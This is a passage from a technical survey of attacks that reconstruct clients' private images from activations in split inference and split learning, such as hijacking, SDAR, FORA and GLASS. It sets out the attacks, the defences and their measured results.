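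Correct classification constrains the shadow model only loosely, however, and the constraint weakens as the split point gets deeper. If the server holds only the final layer, the shadow model just has to turn each picture of a dog into a vector that this layer scores as "dog". Many functions do this, and most encode the dog's position and colour differently from the real client, or not at all. Searching for an image whose shadow-model output matches the smashed data can therefore return the wrong picture.

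### What the attacks recovered

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Each cell shows the SSIM, then the PSNR in decibels.

| Attack | After 1st convolution | After 4th | After 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (rMLE) | 0.996 / 37.6 | 0.694 / 19.5 | 0.163 / 13.4 |
| Inverse network, same training set | 0.999 / 49.9 | 0.694 / 19.8 | 0.312 / 15.4 |
| Inverse network, other images of the same kind | 0.999 / 49.0 | 0.680 / 19.4 | 0.220 / 14.0 |
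| Inverse network, random noise | 1.000 / 48.6 | 0.293 / 12.8 | 0.044 / 12.4 |
| Query-free, same data and architecture | 0.910 / 21.2 | 0.175 / 12.7 | 0.042 / 11.1 |
| Query-free, different data and architecture | 0.155 / 13.1 | 0.047 / 11.3 | 0.079 / 11.5 |

He et al. classed any image with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable. He, Zhang and Lee explained in a follow-up paper, *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge–Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems* (2020), that images with an SSIM above 0.3 or a PSNR above 10 dB were recognisable by eye. They report no test with other viewers.

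The PSNR half of that rule is far too lenient for CIFAR-10. Pixel values there typically lie about 63 steps out of 255 from the average, so a plain grey square has a PSNR of about 12 dB. Every result in the table exceeds 10 dB, including several that are no closer to the original than the grey square. The SSIM threshold is more useful, but its exact value is arbitrary. The inverse network's 0.312 after the sixth convolution passes, while the 0.293 that an inverse network trained on noise achieved after the fourth fails.

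When the network is split after the first convolution, almost any attacker with access to the client's layers recovers the image nearly perfectly. This layer applies 64 filters at each position, and He and colleagues split the network before the ReLU. The client therefore sends about 60,000 numbers, each a linear combination of the image's 3,072 pixel values. Inverting such a linear map takes no knowledge of what photographs look like, which explains why random noise worked as well as real images for training the inverse network.

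After the fourth convolution, the smashed data still contain roughly ten times as many numbers as the image, but the client has applied ReLU several times and pooled the activations. An inverse network trained on natural images can use what it learned about them to fill in what these steps removed. An inverse network trained on noise lacks this knowledge, and the SSIM of its reconstructions was less than half as high. It made little difference whether the natural images came from the classifier's own training set.

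After the sixth convolution, the white-box attack, rMLE, reached an SSIM of only 0.163, about half the inverse network's 0.312. The same thing happened with LeNet after its second convolution, where rMLE scored 0.600 and the inverse network, trained on other digits, scored 0.805. These gaps are due to a weakness in rMLE, because an attacker who knows the weights can run any image through the client's layers and so can also train an inverse network. The activations must contain at least as much information as the better attack recovered, so the rMLE scores understate the leak.

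The query-free results are less regular. On CIFAR-10, with the split after the fourth convolution, an attack using a shadow model with the wrong architecture reached an SSIM of 0.271, compared with 0.175 for the right architecture. On MNIST, with the split after the first convolution, a shadow model trained on different digits gave 0.912, compared with 0.742 for one trained on the original digits. He and colleagues give a single figure for each case, so random variation in training may explain some of these differences. The overall pattern is clearer. Query-free attacks recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 images only from the first layer. Handwritten digits were much easier to recover, and the SSIM on MNIST after the second convolution was 0.323 even with different data and a different architecture.

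### The advice for choosing a split point

He and colleagues concluded that reconstruction gets harder as the client runs more layers. They split LeNet after each layer in turn and ran the query-free attack on each split. The reconstructions got worse gradually through the convolutional layers, then much worse at the first fully connected layer. They attributed the sharp drop to the fully connected layer, which mixes positions and usually has fewer outputs than inputs. They advised keeping at least one fully connected layer on the device.

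This was strong advice to draw from one small network and the weakest of the three attacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox had already recovered colours and rough positions from all three of AlexNet's fully connected layers. A fully connected layer removes detail, but a server operator may learn enough without it. Fully connected layers also come last in these networks, so the client would have to run every convolutional layer first, which He and colleagues acknowledge can be too much computation for a small device. On AlexNet, the client would also have to run FC6, the layer that Kang and colleagues found most worth sending to the server.

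Their second conclusion was that an attacker needs to know what kind of data the classifier was trained on, but does not need the training set itself. They recommended that owners restrict queries to the client's layers and train on data whose distribution attackers don't know. Restricting queries is practical, but owners can rarely keep the distribution secret because the purpose of a service usually reveals it. He and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that an attacker can collect faces to attack a face recogniser and medical records to attack a diagnostic system. The attacker may not need many examples. Li and colleagues measured the leak accurately using fewer than 1,000 images plus altered copies, and got similar results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a related set with different classes.

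He and colleagues (2019) also listed enclaves, adding noise and computing on encrypted data as possible defences. In *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) still wrote that little was known about how robust the defences against such attacks were.

### Why depth looked safer than it was

The claim that deeper splits protect images depends on the strength of the attack, and the 2019 attacks used very weak image priors. He et al. had said that λ, the weight on smoothness, should grow as the split point gets deeper. But their 2020 paper reports λ = 0 for every split before the first fully connected layer and λ = 0.1 after it. The white-box scores on MNIST are the same in both papers, so the 2019 attack on LeNet's convolutional layers almost certainly had no image prior. If the CIFAR-10 attack used the same setting, it searched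 for any image that fitted the activations, and only its grey starting point steered it towards natural ones. Such a search fails at deep splits even when only one plausible photograph fits the activations.

In December 2019, the month He and colleagues presented their work, Narra, Lin and colleagues drew the same conclusion about depth from failed attacks. Their paper, *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments*, proposed Origami, a system that protects only the first few layers of a network and runs the rest in the open. They tested it with a conditional GAN that tried to rebuild the input from the activations. When the GAN failed, they judged that protecting the first four of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers was enough. On the larger VGG-19, Origami ran 15 times as fast as a version that kept every layer inside an enclave.

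Narra and colleagues showed only that one kind of attacker, a GAN, failed. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, VGG-16's activations after four convolutions and the next pooling step still contain about 401,000 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the photograph. Four years earlier, Dosovitskiy and Brox had rebuilt recognisable photographs from AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer. The GAN may therefore have failed because of how Narra and colleagues built or trained it, rather than because the activations lacked information.

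*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, published in 2026, still relies on the 2019 attacks for the claim that attack success "degrades significantly with network depth", and offers the number of local layers as a privacy setting. In its test, moving the split from two layers to eight cut the attacker's token accuracy from 59% to about 35%. The reduction is real for the attack it tested, but the difference could be much smaller against a stronger one.

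*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls rMLE the pioneering attack of its kind. It reports that earlier attacks worked only on shallow, simple networks such as LeNet and on images of at most about 64 by 64 pixels, mainly because they made poor use of what an attacker could learn from public images. The attack in *DRAG*, which uses a diffusion model as its prior, recovered detailed images from the twelfth layer of a vision transformer, a far deeper split than any that He and colleagues tried.

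## 2020 to 2026: attacks during training, when the client's layers are unknown

Split learning gives an attacker more information and control than split inference does. The client sends activations for every batch of training images on each pass through the data, usually with the labels. The server's layers adapt to the client's during training, so the server's weights come to hold information about the client's data. A malicious server can also change the client's layers through the gradients it returns.

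During training, the client's weights change at every step, so an inverse network that works on one batch may fail on a later one. The attacker also can't query the client's layers, because the client chooses the inputs.

### Steering the client towards known activations

Pasquini and colleagues avoided both difficulties with their feature-space hijacking attack, in which the server changes what the client's layers learn. The malicious server ignores the agreed task and trains three networks of its own on public images from the same domain as the client's, such as faces. These images don't need labels and don't have to include any of the client's.

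The first network, the pilot *E*, turns an image into activations of the same size as the client's smashed data. The second, an inverse network *h*, turns those activations back into the image. The two train together on the public images x′ to minimise

‖h(E(x′)) − x′‖²

The third network is a discriminator *D*, which estimates the probability that a set of activations came from the pilot rather than from the client's layers *f*. With x standing for a private image, *D* learns by minimising

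log(1 − D(E(x′))) + log D(f(x))

The server then sends the client the gradient of a different loss:

log(1 − D(f(x)))

The client applies this gradient as if it came from the classification task, and each step makes its activations harder to distinguish from the pilot's. Once they are close enough, the attacker applies *h* to the smashed data and gets the private images.

The attacker can't compare f(x) with E(x) for each image without knowing x, so it relies on the discriminator, which only tests whether the two collections of activations look alike overall. In principle, the client's network could pass this test while mapping every handwritten 3 to activations that the pilot produces for an 8, and *h* would then reconstruct the wrong digit. Pasquini and colleagues kept the pilot network small and simple to give the client a smooth target, and in their experiments *h* mostly reconstructed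 the images correctly.

They attacked a residual network, a common type of image classifier, split at four depths. Good reconstructions took about 1,000 training steps on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Omniglot, which has handwritten characters from many alphabets, took 2,000 steps, and the celebrity faces of CelebA took 3,000. A deeper split slowed the attack but had little effect on the final error. The advice from He and colleagues to run more layers on the device therefore gives little protection here, probably because the attacker is training those extra layers too. Clients also depend on the server to report how well the model is doing, so the server's operator can prolong training until the attack has worked.

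The public images don't have to match the private ones closely. Pasquini and colleagues attacked CelebA using UTKFace, a face collection with a wider range of ages and ethnicities, and the error hardly rose. When they attacked UTKFace using CelebA, they recovered images of infants and greyscale photographs, although CelebA has neither. They also removed one digit at a time from the public MNIST images, and the attack still reconstructed the missing digit. The error rose slightly for every digit except zero, where it rose more.

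An attacker who wants only one fact about each image can replace *h* with a classifier for that fact. This version identified gender in the CelebA and UTKFace photographs with over 90% accuracy, in fewer steps than a full reconstruction needs. Keeping the last layers and the labels on the client doesn't prevent the attack, because the server can feed those layers forged inputs and ignore the gradients that come back.

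### Detecting a hijacker

Pasquini and colleagues expected hijacking to be hard to detect because the client never holds the whole network and so can't test whether it is learning to classify. Even if the client computes the loss itself, the server can train a dummy network just to make that loss fall, while the client's first layers receive gradients from the discriminator.

However, none of their three loss functions uses the labels, so a hijacker's gradients, unlike an honest server's, do not depend on them. *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning* (Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called SplitGuard that exploits this weakness. The client occasionally sends a batch with false labels and compares the gradients it gets back with those for correctly labelled batches. If the two kinds of gradient are too similar,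 the client stops training. The paper also describes SplitSpy, an attack designed to evade SplitGuard. The attacker finds the examples whose labels fit the model's predictions worst, assumes those labels are false, and leaves the examples out of the hijacking step.

A later detector, the Gradients Scrutinizer, needs no false labels. It computes a similarity score from the returned gradients and halts training when the score drops below a threshold. Xu, Yang and colleagues tested it in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* on a CIFAR-10 classifier split after the second of four possible cut layers. The detector caught the hijacking, and the attacker's reconstructed images were poor.

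Hijacking also ruins the model the client wanted to train. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that the classification loss fell much more slowly under hijacking than under an attack that follows the protocol. A client that tests the finished model will notice the damage. An attacker who follows the protocol returns only correct gradients, so the client cannot detect the attack from them, and both sides end up with a working classifier.

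### Guessing the image and the weights together

The first of these passive attacks, by Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, needs no data at all. The attacker knows only the architecture of the client's layers and sets up a copy *g* with random weights θ. Given the smashed data *z* for one image, the attacker alternates between two searches:

x̃ = argmin over x of [ ‖g(x; θ) − z‖² + λ · TV(x) ]

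θ̃ = argmin over θ of ‖g(x̃; θ) − z‖²

The first search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image, as in He and colleagues' white-box attack, with total variation (TV) as the image prior. The second holds the image fixed and adjusts the weights. Updating the image and weights at the same time often gave poor results. Inverting one image took one to five minutes on a personal computer.

UnSplit also gives the attacker a working copy of the client's layers. With the split after the first layer, the copy and the server's layers together classified 97% of MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 98% for the real network. On CIFAR-10, they classified 58% correctly, compared with 71%. The copies were much worse when the split was deeper. With the split after six layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 19%, compared with 10% for guessing.

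The reconstructions were weaker than the copies. Averaged over six split points, the mean squared error on CIFAR-10 was 0.083. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a grey square has an error of about 0.06, so most of these images were no closer to the originals than the grey square would be. Later teams had even less success. Xu and colleagues found that UnSplit almost failed even at the first split point, and Semenov and colleagues could reproduce good images only when the client held a single layer. Zhu and colleagues got unrecognisable images at every depth they tried, and needed more than an hour of computing for each training batch.

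UnSplit has to estimate both the image and the client's weights from one set of activations. If the client's layer only multiplies its input by weights, an image at half the brightness and weights twice as large produce exactly the same output as the true pair. UnSplit can therefore match the activations perfectly with the wrong image and the wrong weights, and the smoothness prior rules out few of these wrong pairs.

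Erdoğan and colleagues had more success with labels. They considered a client that keeps only the last layer of the network, to hide its labels. The attacker recovered every label by making a random copy of that layer, computing the gradient that each possible label would produce and picking the label whose gradient was closest to the one the client returned.

### Training an imitation client

Three later attacks use public images to determine which weights and images are correct. Like the 2019 query-free attack by He and colleagues, they build a shadow model of the client, but they train it alongside the real client. They then train an inverse network on the shadow model's activations and apply it to the real client's activations.

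Gao and Zhang presented the first, PCAT, in 2023. According to Zhu and colleagues, the attacker trains the shadow model on labelled images to classify well when connected to the server's current layers, whose weights stay fixed during this step. The shadow model changes as the server's layers do. This constrains the shadow model more than He and colleagues' attack did, because it has to fit the server's layers throughout training, not only at the end.

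It is still a loose one. Zhu and colleagues trained a bare version of this attack and found that the shadow model classified the attacker's images as well as the real client's layers classified theirs, while computing different activations. The inverse network worked almost perfectly on the shadow model's activations and failed on the client's. Their own attack, SDAR, adds a discriminator *D* that learns to tell the shadow model's activations from the client's. The shadow model *g* then minimises

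CrossEntropy(f₂(g(x′)), y′) − λ₁ log D(g(x′))

where f₂ stands for the server's layers, x′ for one of the attacker's images and y′ for its label. *D* now estimates the probability that the activations came from the real client. Hijacking uses a discriminator to move the client towards the attacker's network, whereas SDAR moves the attacker's network towards the client and leaves the client alone. A second discriminator penalises the inverse network when its output for the real smashed data doesn't look like a photograph.

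Zhu and colleagues tested SDAR on ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer classifier, with half of CIFAR-10 as the client's data and the other half as the attacker's. With nine layers on the client, the mean squared error was 0.008 for SDAR and 0.024 for PCAT. With 15 layers, the errors rose to 0.021 and 0.057, or PSNRs of roughly 17 and 12 dB. At that depth, PCAT's error was about the same as a grey square's, while SDAR's images were still recognisable and only slightly worse than those from hijacking.

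Removing only SDAR's discriminator for activations raised the error at 15 layers from 0.021 to 0.058, while removing only the one for images raised it to 0.023. So almost all the improvement over PCAT came from making the shadow model's activations resemble the client's.

SDAR still worked fairly well under less favourable conditions. Giving the attacker a twentieth as many images as the client raised the error to 0.030, and building the shadow model with the wrong architecture raised it to 0.026. When the client held all 19 convolutional layers and the server held only the final layer, with 650 weights, the error was still falling during training. Client layers with more filters made the attack easier because the client then sends more numbers per image. This partly explains PCAT's better results in its original tests, which used layers of up to 512 filters and at most four convolutional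 layers on the client, whereas ResNet-20 has at most 64 filters per layer.

SDAR can also recover the client's private labels. The attacker trains a second shadow model for the client's last layers, and randomises some of the training labels so that this model doesn't memorise the attacker's own images. On CIFAR-10, SDAR inferred about 98% of the client's labels. ResNet-20 normally classifies about 91% of unseen images correctly, so the higher accuracy supports Zhu and colleagues' claim that the server's layers memorise the client's examples.

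They left open whether a passive attack could work with unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues' attack, FORA, presented at the CVPR conference in 2024, does. It ignores both the labels and the server's layers and trains the shadow model only to produce activations like the client's. A discriminator supplies one measure of likeness. The other, multi-kernel maximum mean discrepancy, is

‖ average of φ(g(x′)) − average of φ(f(x)) ‖

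where φ expands each set of activations into a much longer list of features. Two collections of activations can have the same plain average and still differ in spread or shape. With a suitable φ, the averages of the expanded lists agree only if the two distributions do.

Xu and colleagues gave the attacker 5,000 CINIC-10 images for attacking CIFAR-10, which has the same classes, and 10,000 FFHQ faces for attacking CelebA. They instead gave PCAT some of the client's private images, 5% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of CelebA. The table shows the PSNR in decibels at four split points, from shallow to deep.

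| Split point | CIFAR-10: UnSplit | PCAT | FORA | CelebA: UnSplit | PCAT | FORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 13.5 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 13.2 | 18.9 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 11.1 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 13.0 |

FORA's lead over PCAT on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to data, since PCAT had 2,500 images (5% of the training set) and FORA had twice as many. On CelebA, PCAT did worse than FORA even with about 16,000 private faces. All three attacks failed at the deepest CIFAR-10 split.

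The choice of public images mattered more for faces than for objects. When Xu and colleagues replaced FFHQ with other photographs from CelebA itself, FORA's PSNR at the second split point rose from 17.1 to 21.6 dB. The same change on CIFAR-10 added only 0.6 dB. They suggest that the attack is sensitive to how images are cropped and aligned, which differs between face datasets.

The next table sets out what the attacker needs in each case.

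| Attack | Follows the protocol? | Images needed | Client's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | No, sends false gradients | Similar, unlabelled | Not needed |
| UnSplit | Yes | None | Needed |
| PCAT | Yes | Similar, labelled | Not needed, can help |
| SDAR | Yes | Similar, labelled | Not needed, can help |
| FORA | Yes | Similar, unlabelled | Not needed |

Xu and colleagues write that PCAT depends on having part of the client's private data, but Zhu and colleagues ran it with separate images and got worse results than the PCAT paper reports.

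### What a fully connected client hides

Every attack in the table requires either similar images or the client's architecture. Zhu and colleagues suspected that an attacker with neither would find it "very challenging, if not impossible" to recover the data. Semenov and colleagues proved that, for one kind of client, even knowing the architecture is not enough to recover the data without prior knowledge of it.

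Suppose the client holds a single fully connected layer. Write its images as the rows of a matrix *X* and its weights as a matrix *W*, so that the smashed data are *Z* = *XW*. Let *U* be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which UUᵀ is the identity. Replace the images with *XU* and the starting weights with UᵀW. Then, with γ for the step size and *G* for the gradient that the server returns,

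(XU)(UᵀW) = XW

UᵀW − γ(XU)ᵀG = Uᵀ(W − γXᵀG)

The first line shows that the activations are the same. The second shows that after a training step the altered weights are still Uᵀ times the original ones, so the activations stay the same at every later step. *U* could, for example, shuffle the pixels. A client that trains on scrambled photographs, with its starting weights scrambled to match, sends exactly the same activations as it would for the originals, so no attacker can tell from the activations which set of photographs the client used.

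If the client trains on all its images at once, the attacker can still learn how similar each pair of images is. The client's activations change by −γXXᵀG from one step to the next, and over enough steps the attacker can solve for XXᵀ, whose entries measure these similarities. A server training with a hospital might find out that two scans are nearly identical without being able to see either.

Prior knowledge weakens the protection further. An attacker who knows that the data are photographs can reject scrambled versions, and since the same *U* applies to every image, each additional image makes a wrong guess easier to reject. The proof also has narrower limits:

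- It is exact for plain gradient descent, with full or partial batches. With Adam it is not exact, because a rotation changes the step size that Adam sets for each weight. Semenov and colleagues show only that training with Adam still reaches the same final loss, under extra assumptions.
- It does not cover convolutional clients. Because a convolution's filters are small, most entries of its weight matrix are zero. Multiplying by *U* fills in the zeros, and the result is no longer a convolution.
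- It does not protect a client whose starting weights the attacker knows, unless the client secretly rotates its data first. Without that step, an attacker who knows an invertible *W* computes *X* as ZW⁻¹. A client that runs a published, already trained model can't simply rotate its data, because the model's weights fit the unrotated inputs.
- It assumes continuous inputs. Semenov and colleagues note that it may not help with language models, whose inputs are discrete.

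They also tested the idea on two attacks. On MNIST, UnSplit matched the activations of a fully connected client with an error of 0.00000003, compared with 0.02 for a convolutional client. But its reconstructed images were worse, with an error of 0.27 for the fully connected client and 0.05 for the convolutional one. The attack had matched the activations almost perfectly with the wrong images, as the proof predicts. Raising the weight on smoothness to as much as 100 did not help.

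Hijacking failed against fully connected clients too, but the proof doesn't explain why, because a hijacker has prior knowledge from similar public images. Semenov and colleagues observed that the client's layers collapsed, so the inverse network reconstructed images of all classes as only a few kinds of picture. This is a well-known failure of training against a discriminator, and a better training method might avoid it. They did not try SDAR or FORA. On CIFAR-10, which has harder images, a client with fully connected layers gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for a convolutional one.

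### Copying the client's layers from the geometry of their activations

An attacker who can run inputs through the client's layers is in a much stronger position. *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in vertical federated learning, where clients hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and a hospital might. An honest-but-curious server sends inputs to a client, collects the activations and trains a copy of the client's layers to reproduce them. Some defences add noise to the activations to make the copy less accurate, and others give the client more than one model. *Model Rake* uses two, and its analysis shows that, under some assumptions, a copy fitted to both converges to their average and so imitates neither. The same averaging blurred the output of inverse networks trained with squared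 error.

Zhang and colleagues' attack, VENOM, uses both the exact values of the activations and which ones lie close together. It first maps the activations the server has received into a cleaner space using contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related items near each other and unrelated ones far apart. It then records each item's neighbours in that space and trains the copy to match the activations and keep the same neighbours. Noise shifts individual activations, but the neighbourhoods tend to survive because a defence that scattered similar inputs would also make them harder for the server's layers to classify. Across six datasets, VENOM made better copies than standard methods, with and without defences, and it still worked when the attacker's inputs came from a different distribution.

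Queries also remove the protection that a fully connected client provides. An attacker who knows both the inputs and the activations can solve *Z* = *XW* for *W* with ordinary linear algebra. If the client secretly rotates its data, the same calculation gives *UW*, which is enough to invert the private activations when the layer doesn't shrink its input. The standard split learning protocol gives the server no way to make such queries, as Erdoğan and colleagues point out, so the danger arises in deployed systems that accept inputs from the server's side.

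## 2021 to 2025: stronger image priors, from untrained networks to GANs

The white-box attack rMLE, which He and colleagues introduced in 2019, searched over pixels with at most a smoothness rule to guide it, and it missed information at deep splits. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers improved on it mostly by searching instead over the weights of a network that produces the image, or over the codes and activations inside a trained image generator.

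### Why smoothness fails at deep layers

Total variation compares only neighbouring pixels, so it doesn't measure larger shapes. Moving the mouth in a portrait up to the forehead hardly changes the penalty. This matters little for activations near the input, because each depends on a small patch of the image and together they fix where everything is. But a deep activation summarises a large area, and many arrangements of that area give nearly the same value. Most of these arrangements can be smooth without looking like a photograph. A larger weight on smoothness doesn't help, because it only pushes the reconstruction towards a single flat colour.

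Qiu and colleagues ran rMLE against ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, on CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels. The PSNR was 24.1 dB at the shallowest of three split points and 14.1 dB at the deepest.

### Searching the weights of an untrained network

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, found that a convolutional network favours natural images even before training. They gave a network *N* with random weights θ a fixed input *u* of random noise, and adjusted only the weights so that the output matched a target picture x₀:

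θ̂ = argmin over θ of ‖N(u; θ) − x₀‖²

Their default network has two million weights and can eventually reproduce almost any picture, but gradient descent reaches some pictures much sooner than others. The error fell quickly when the target was a photograph, with or without added noise, and slowly when it was pure noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. Stopping early on a noisy photograph therefore gives the photograph without most of the noise. In one test on a heavily compressed JPEG, the output was clean after 2,400 steps, but after 50,000 the network had reproduced the compression artefacts too. Photographs are probably faster to fit because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, which makes repeated textures easier to produce than unrelated pixels.

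Ulyanov and colleagues also inverted AlexNet this way, matching activations instead of pixels. A total variation prior still gave noisy images from FC6 and FC7, while the untrained network gave images that people could often interpret. They showed example images but did not measure the difference.

Singh, Chopra and colleagues (2020), in *DISCO*, a paper presented at the CVPR conference in 2021, turned the idea into an attack on split inference called likelihood maximisation. With *f* for the client's layers and *z* for the smashed data, it solves

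θ̂ = argmin over θ of ‖f(N(u; θ)) − z‖²

and returns the image N(u; θ̂). The attacker needs the client's weights but no example images. Against an undefended ResNet-18 split after its fourth block, the reconstructed faces had an average SSIM of 0.88 and a PSNR of 31.6 dB. When Qiu and colleagues compared it with rMLE, it scored about 5 dB higher at both the shallowest and the deepest split point. They describe the network as pretrained, whereas Singh and colleagues specify random weights, so the two teams may not have run quite the same attack.

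An untrained network has a bias towards edges and textures but no information about faces. Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect their network to fill in a missing part of a face correctly. Likelihood maximisation has the same weakness at deep splits, where the activations determine less of the image.

### Inverting a deep network one block at a time

Dong, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, studied an attacker who has the client's weights but no images. They wanted to use a trained inverse network, which is fast, but they had no data to train it on, and networks with dozens of layers are hard to invert in one step.

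Dong's team obtained training images from the client's own layers. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using means and variances recorded during training and stored with the weights. The attacker starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the activations at every such layer have the stored mean and variance, with an added smoothness penalty. The team made 10,000 synthetic images this way, compared with the 1.28 million real ones in ImageNet's training set. An attacker can therefore get part of an image prior from a published network that uses batch normalisation.

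To handle depth, they trained a small inverse module for each block of the client, starting with the block nearest the input. Each module learns to reduce the sum of three errors, all measured as absolute differences:

- the error in rebuilding its own block's input;
- the error in the final image after all the modules trained so far have run in sequence, which keeps small mistakes from growing along the chain;
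- the difference between the original's activations and the rebuilt image's activations at every layer of the client.

The modules reconstructed recognisable photographs from ResNet-50's activations after 42 convolutional layers, at ImageNet's usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. Reconstructions were better when ResNet-50 was trained without labels than when it was trained to classify. This agrees with earlier evidence that training for classification discards image detail.

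On RepVGG-A0, a classifier with 22 convolutional blocks, the attack reached a PSNR of 18.8 dB, compared with 10.9 dB for rMLE and 9.1 dB for an inverse network of the kind Dosovitskiy and Brox proposed in 2016. The comparison puts the inverse network at a disadvantage, because it normally trains on real photographs and here had only the synthetic ones. The speed difference is clearer. The attack reconstructed four images in 0.015 seconds, while rMLE took 210 seconds.

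Splitting RepVGG-A0 at a deeper layer gave the client little extra protection over much of the network. Reconstructions from the 8th to the 16th block were about equally good. Quality dropped sharply only in the last two layers, so a client would have to run nearly the whole network to be much better protected. After the final fully connected layer, only the main colour of the image remained.

### Training on the smashed data alone

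Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ginver*, dispensed with synthetic images too. Their attacker collects smashed data from clients and trains an inverse network *h* to minimise

‖f(h(z)) − z‖² + λ · TV(h(z))

This is He and colleagues' objective with h(z) in place of the image. The search is now over the weights of a network that has to handle every client's smashed data, instead of the pixels of one image. It can't fit a different odd-looking image to each set of activations, which may be why smoothness works better as a prior here than in a pixel search.

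Training needs the gradient of the mismatch with respect to the rebuilt image. A white-box attacker computes it by backpropagation. A black-box attacker can estimate it by adding small random patterns δᵢ to the image x̂ = h(z) and querying the client's layers with each result:

gradient ≈ (1/nσ) · sum over i of δᵢ · ‖f(x̂ + σδᵢ) − z‖²

Patterns that raise the mismatch get larger weights than those that lower it, so the sum points in the direction that increases the mismatch. Yin and colleagues used *n* = 50 patterns, in pairs of opposites, with σ = 0.001.

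Yin's team used Ginver to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier modelled on He and colleagues' network. With white-box access and the split after the last convolutional layer, the median SSIM was 0.70. With black-box access, the SSIM was above 0.8 after the fourth convolutional layer, but the images from the last one were unclear. He and colleagues' inverse network trained on random noise did much worse at that depth, but it also needed no auxiliary dataset, although Yin's team presents Ginver as the first black-box attack to need none. Once trained, Ginver reconstructed 100 images in under a second, while rMLE took more than seven minutes.

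### Searching what a face generator can draw

*GAN You See Me?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) made a more radical change by searching only among images that a trained generator can produce. Its attack, GLASS, uses StyleGAN, a GAN that generates realistic faces. StyleGAN's mapping network turns a vector of random numbers *v* into a second vector *w*, and its synthesis network builds the image from a small grid up to full size, using *w* to set the style at each layer. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, the synthesis network takes ten copies of *w*. The possible values of *v* make up the Z space. If the ten copies of *w* can differ, their possible values make up a larger space called W+.

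GLASS searches the Z space first:

v̂ = argmin over v of [ L(f(G(v)), z) + λR(v) + α · TV(G(v)) ]

*G* is the whole generator and *L* is the distance between the two sets of activations. *R* keeps the code close to the ones StyleGAN met in training, which came from a normal distribution:

R(v) = −½ · sum over i of (1 + log σᵢ² − μᵢ² − σᵢ²)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the code. *R* is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, and grows as either moves away from these values. Without *R*, the search can drift to unusual codes from which the generator produces distorted faces.

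The attacker then passes v̂ through the mapping network, makes ten copies of the result and searches W+:

ŵ⁺ = argmin over w⁺ of [ L(f(G(w⁺)), z) + α · TV(G(w⁺)) ]

The two stages work from coarse to fine. In the Z space, a small step changes many features of the face at once, which makes precise adjustment hard, but Li and colleagues argue that the large jumps help the search escape poor solutions. In W+, the attacker can adjust each copy separately. The copies for the first layers control the overall face, and those for the last layers control fine detail. The prior comes almost entirely from the generator. The weight on total variation is only 0.01, compared with 2 for rMLE.

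The target was a ResNet-18 that classified CelebA faces as attractive or not. It had trained on 80,525 photographs of 3,000 people, and StyleGAN had trained on photographs of other people in the same dataset. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels over 40 images, then the average LPIPS, for which lower is better.

| Attack | After block 1 | After block 3 | After block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rMLE | 32.9 / 0.04 | 21.4 / 0.42 | 12.1 / 0.76 |
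| Likelihood maximisation | 32.6 / 0.05 | 23.7 / 0.30 | 12.1 / 0.84 |
| Inverse network | 32.0 / 0.03 | 22.9 / 0.29 | 16.1 / 0.38 |
| GLASS | 36.3 / 0.03 | 25.7 / 0.14 | 13.0 / 0.37 |
| GLASS++ | 35.6 / 0.04 | 26.6 / 0.13 | 16.1 / 0.29 |

After block 1, even the weakest priors gave good images, so the generator had little to add. After block 3, GLASS had half the LPIPS of the older attacks. After block 5, it still produced convincing faces, while rMLE and likelihood maximisation produced nothing useful. But it scored 3 dB lower than a plain inverse network and only matched it on LPIPS. The prior was much stronger, so the weak point was probably the search.

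GLASS++ replaces the Z stage with a trained encoder. One module enlarges the smashed data to the size of an image, and an existing network for finding StyleGAN codes turns the result into the ten vectors of W+. The attacker trains the encoder on public faces. The training loss combines the difference between activations, LPIPS and a penalty on large codes. The W+ search then starts from the encoder's output.

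After block 5, this raised the PSNR from 13.0 to 16.1 dB with the same activations and the same generator, so the generator could produce better images than GLASS had found. GLASS++ still does not beat the inverse network on PSNR at that depth, though its faces are sharper and score better on LPIPS.

### Searching inside the generator

Even the W+ space leaves out many faces. Progressive feature optimisation, or PFO, the attack that Qiu and colleagues published in August 2025, also searches the activations between StyleGAN's own layers. It runs in this order:

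1. Search the Z space from many random starting codes, map the best result to *w* and improve *w*.
2. Run the first block of the synthesis network and record its output.
3. Adjust that output and *w* together, so that the image drawn by the remaining blocks gives activations closer to the smashed data.
4. Pass the improved output through the next block and repeat until the last block produces the image.

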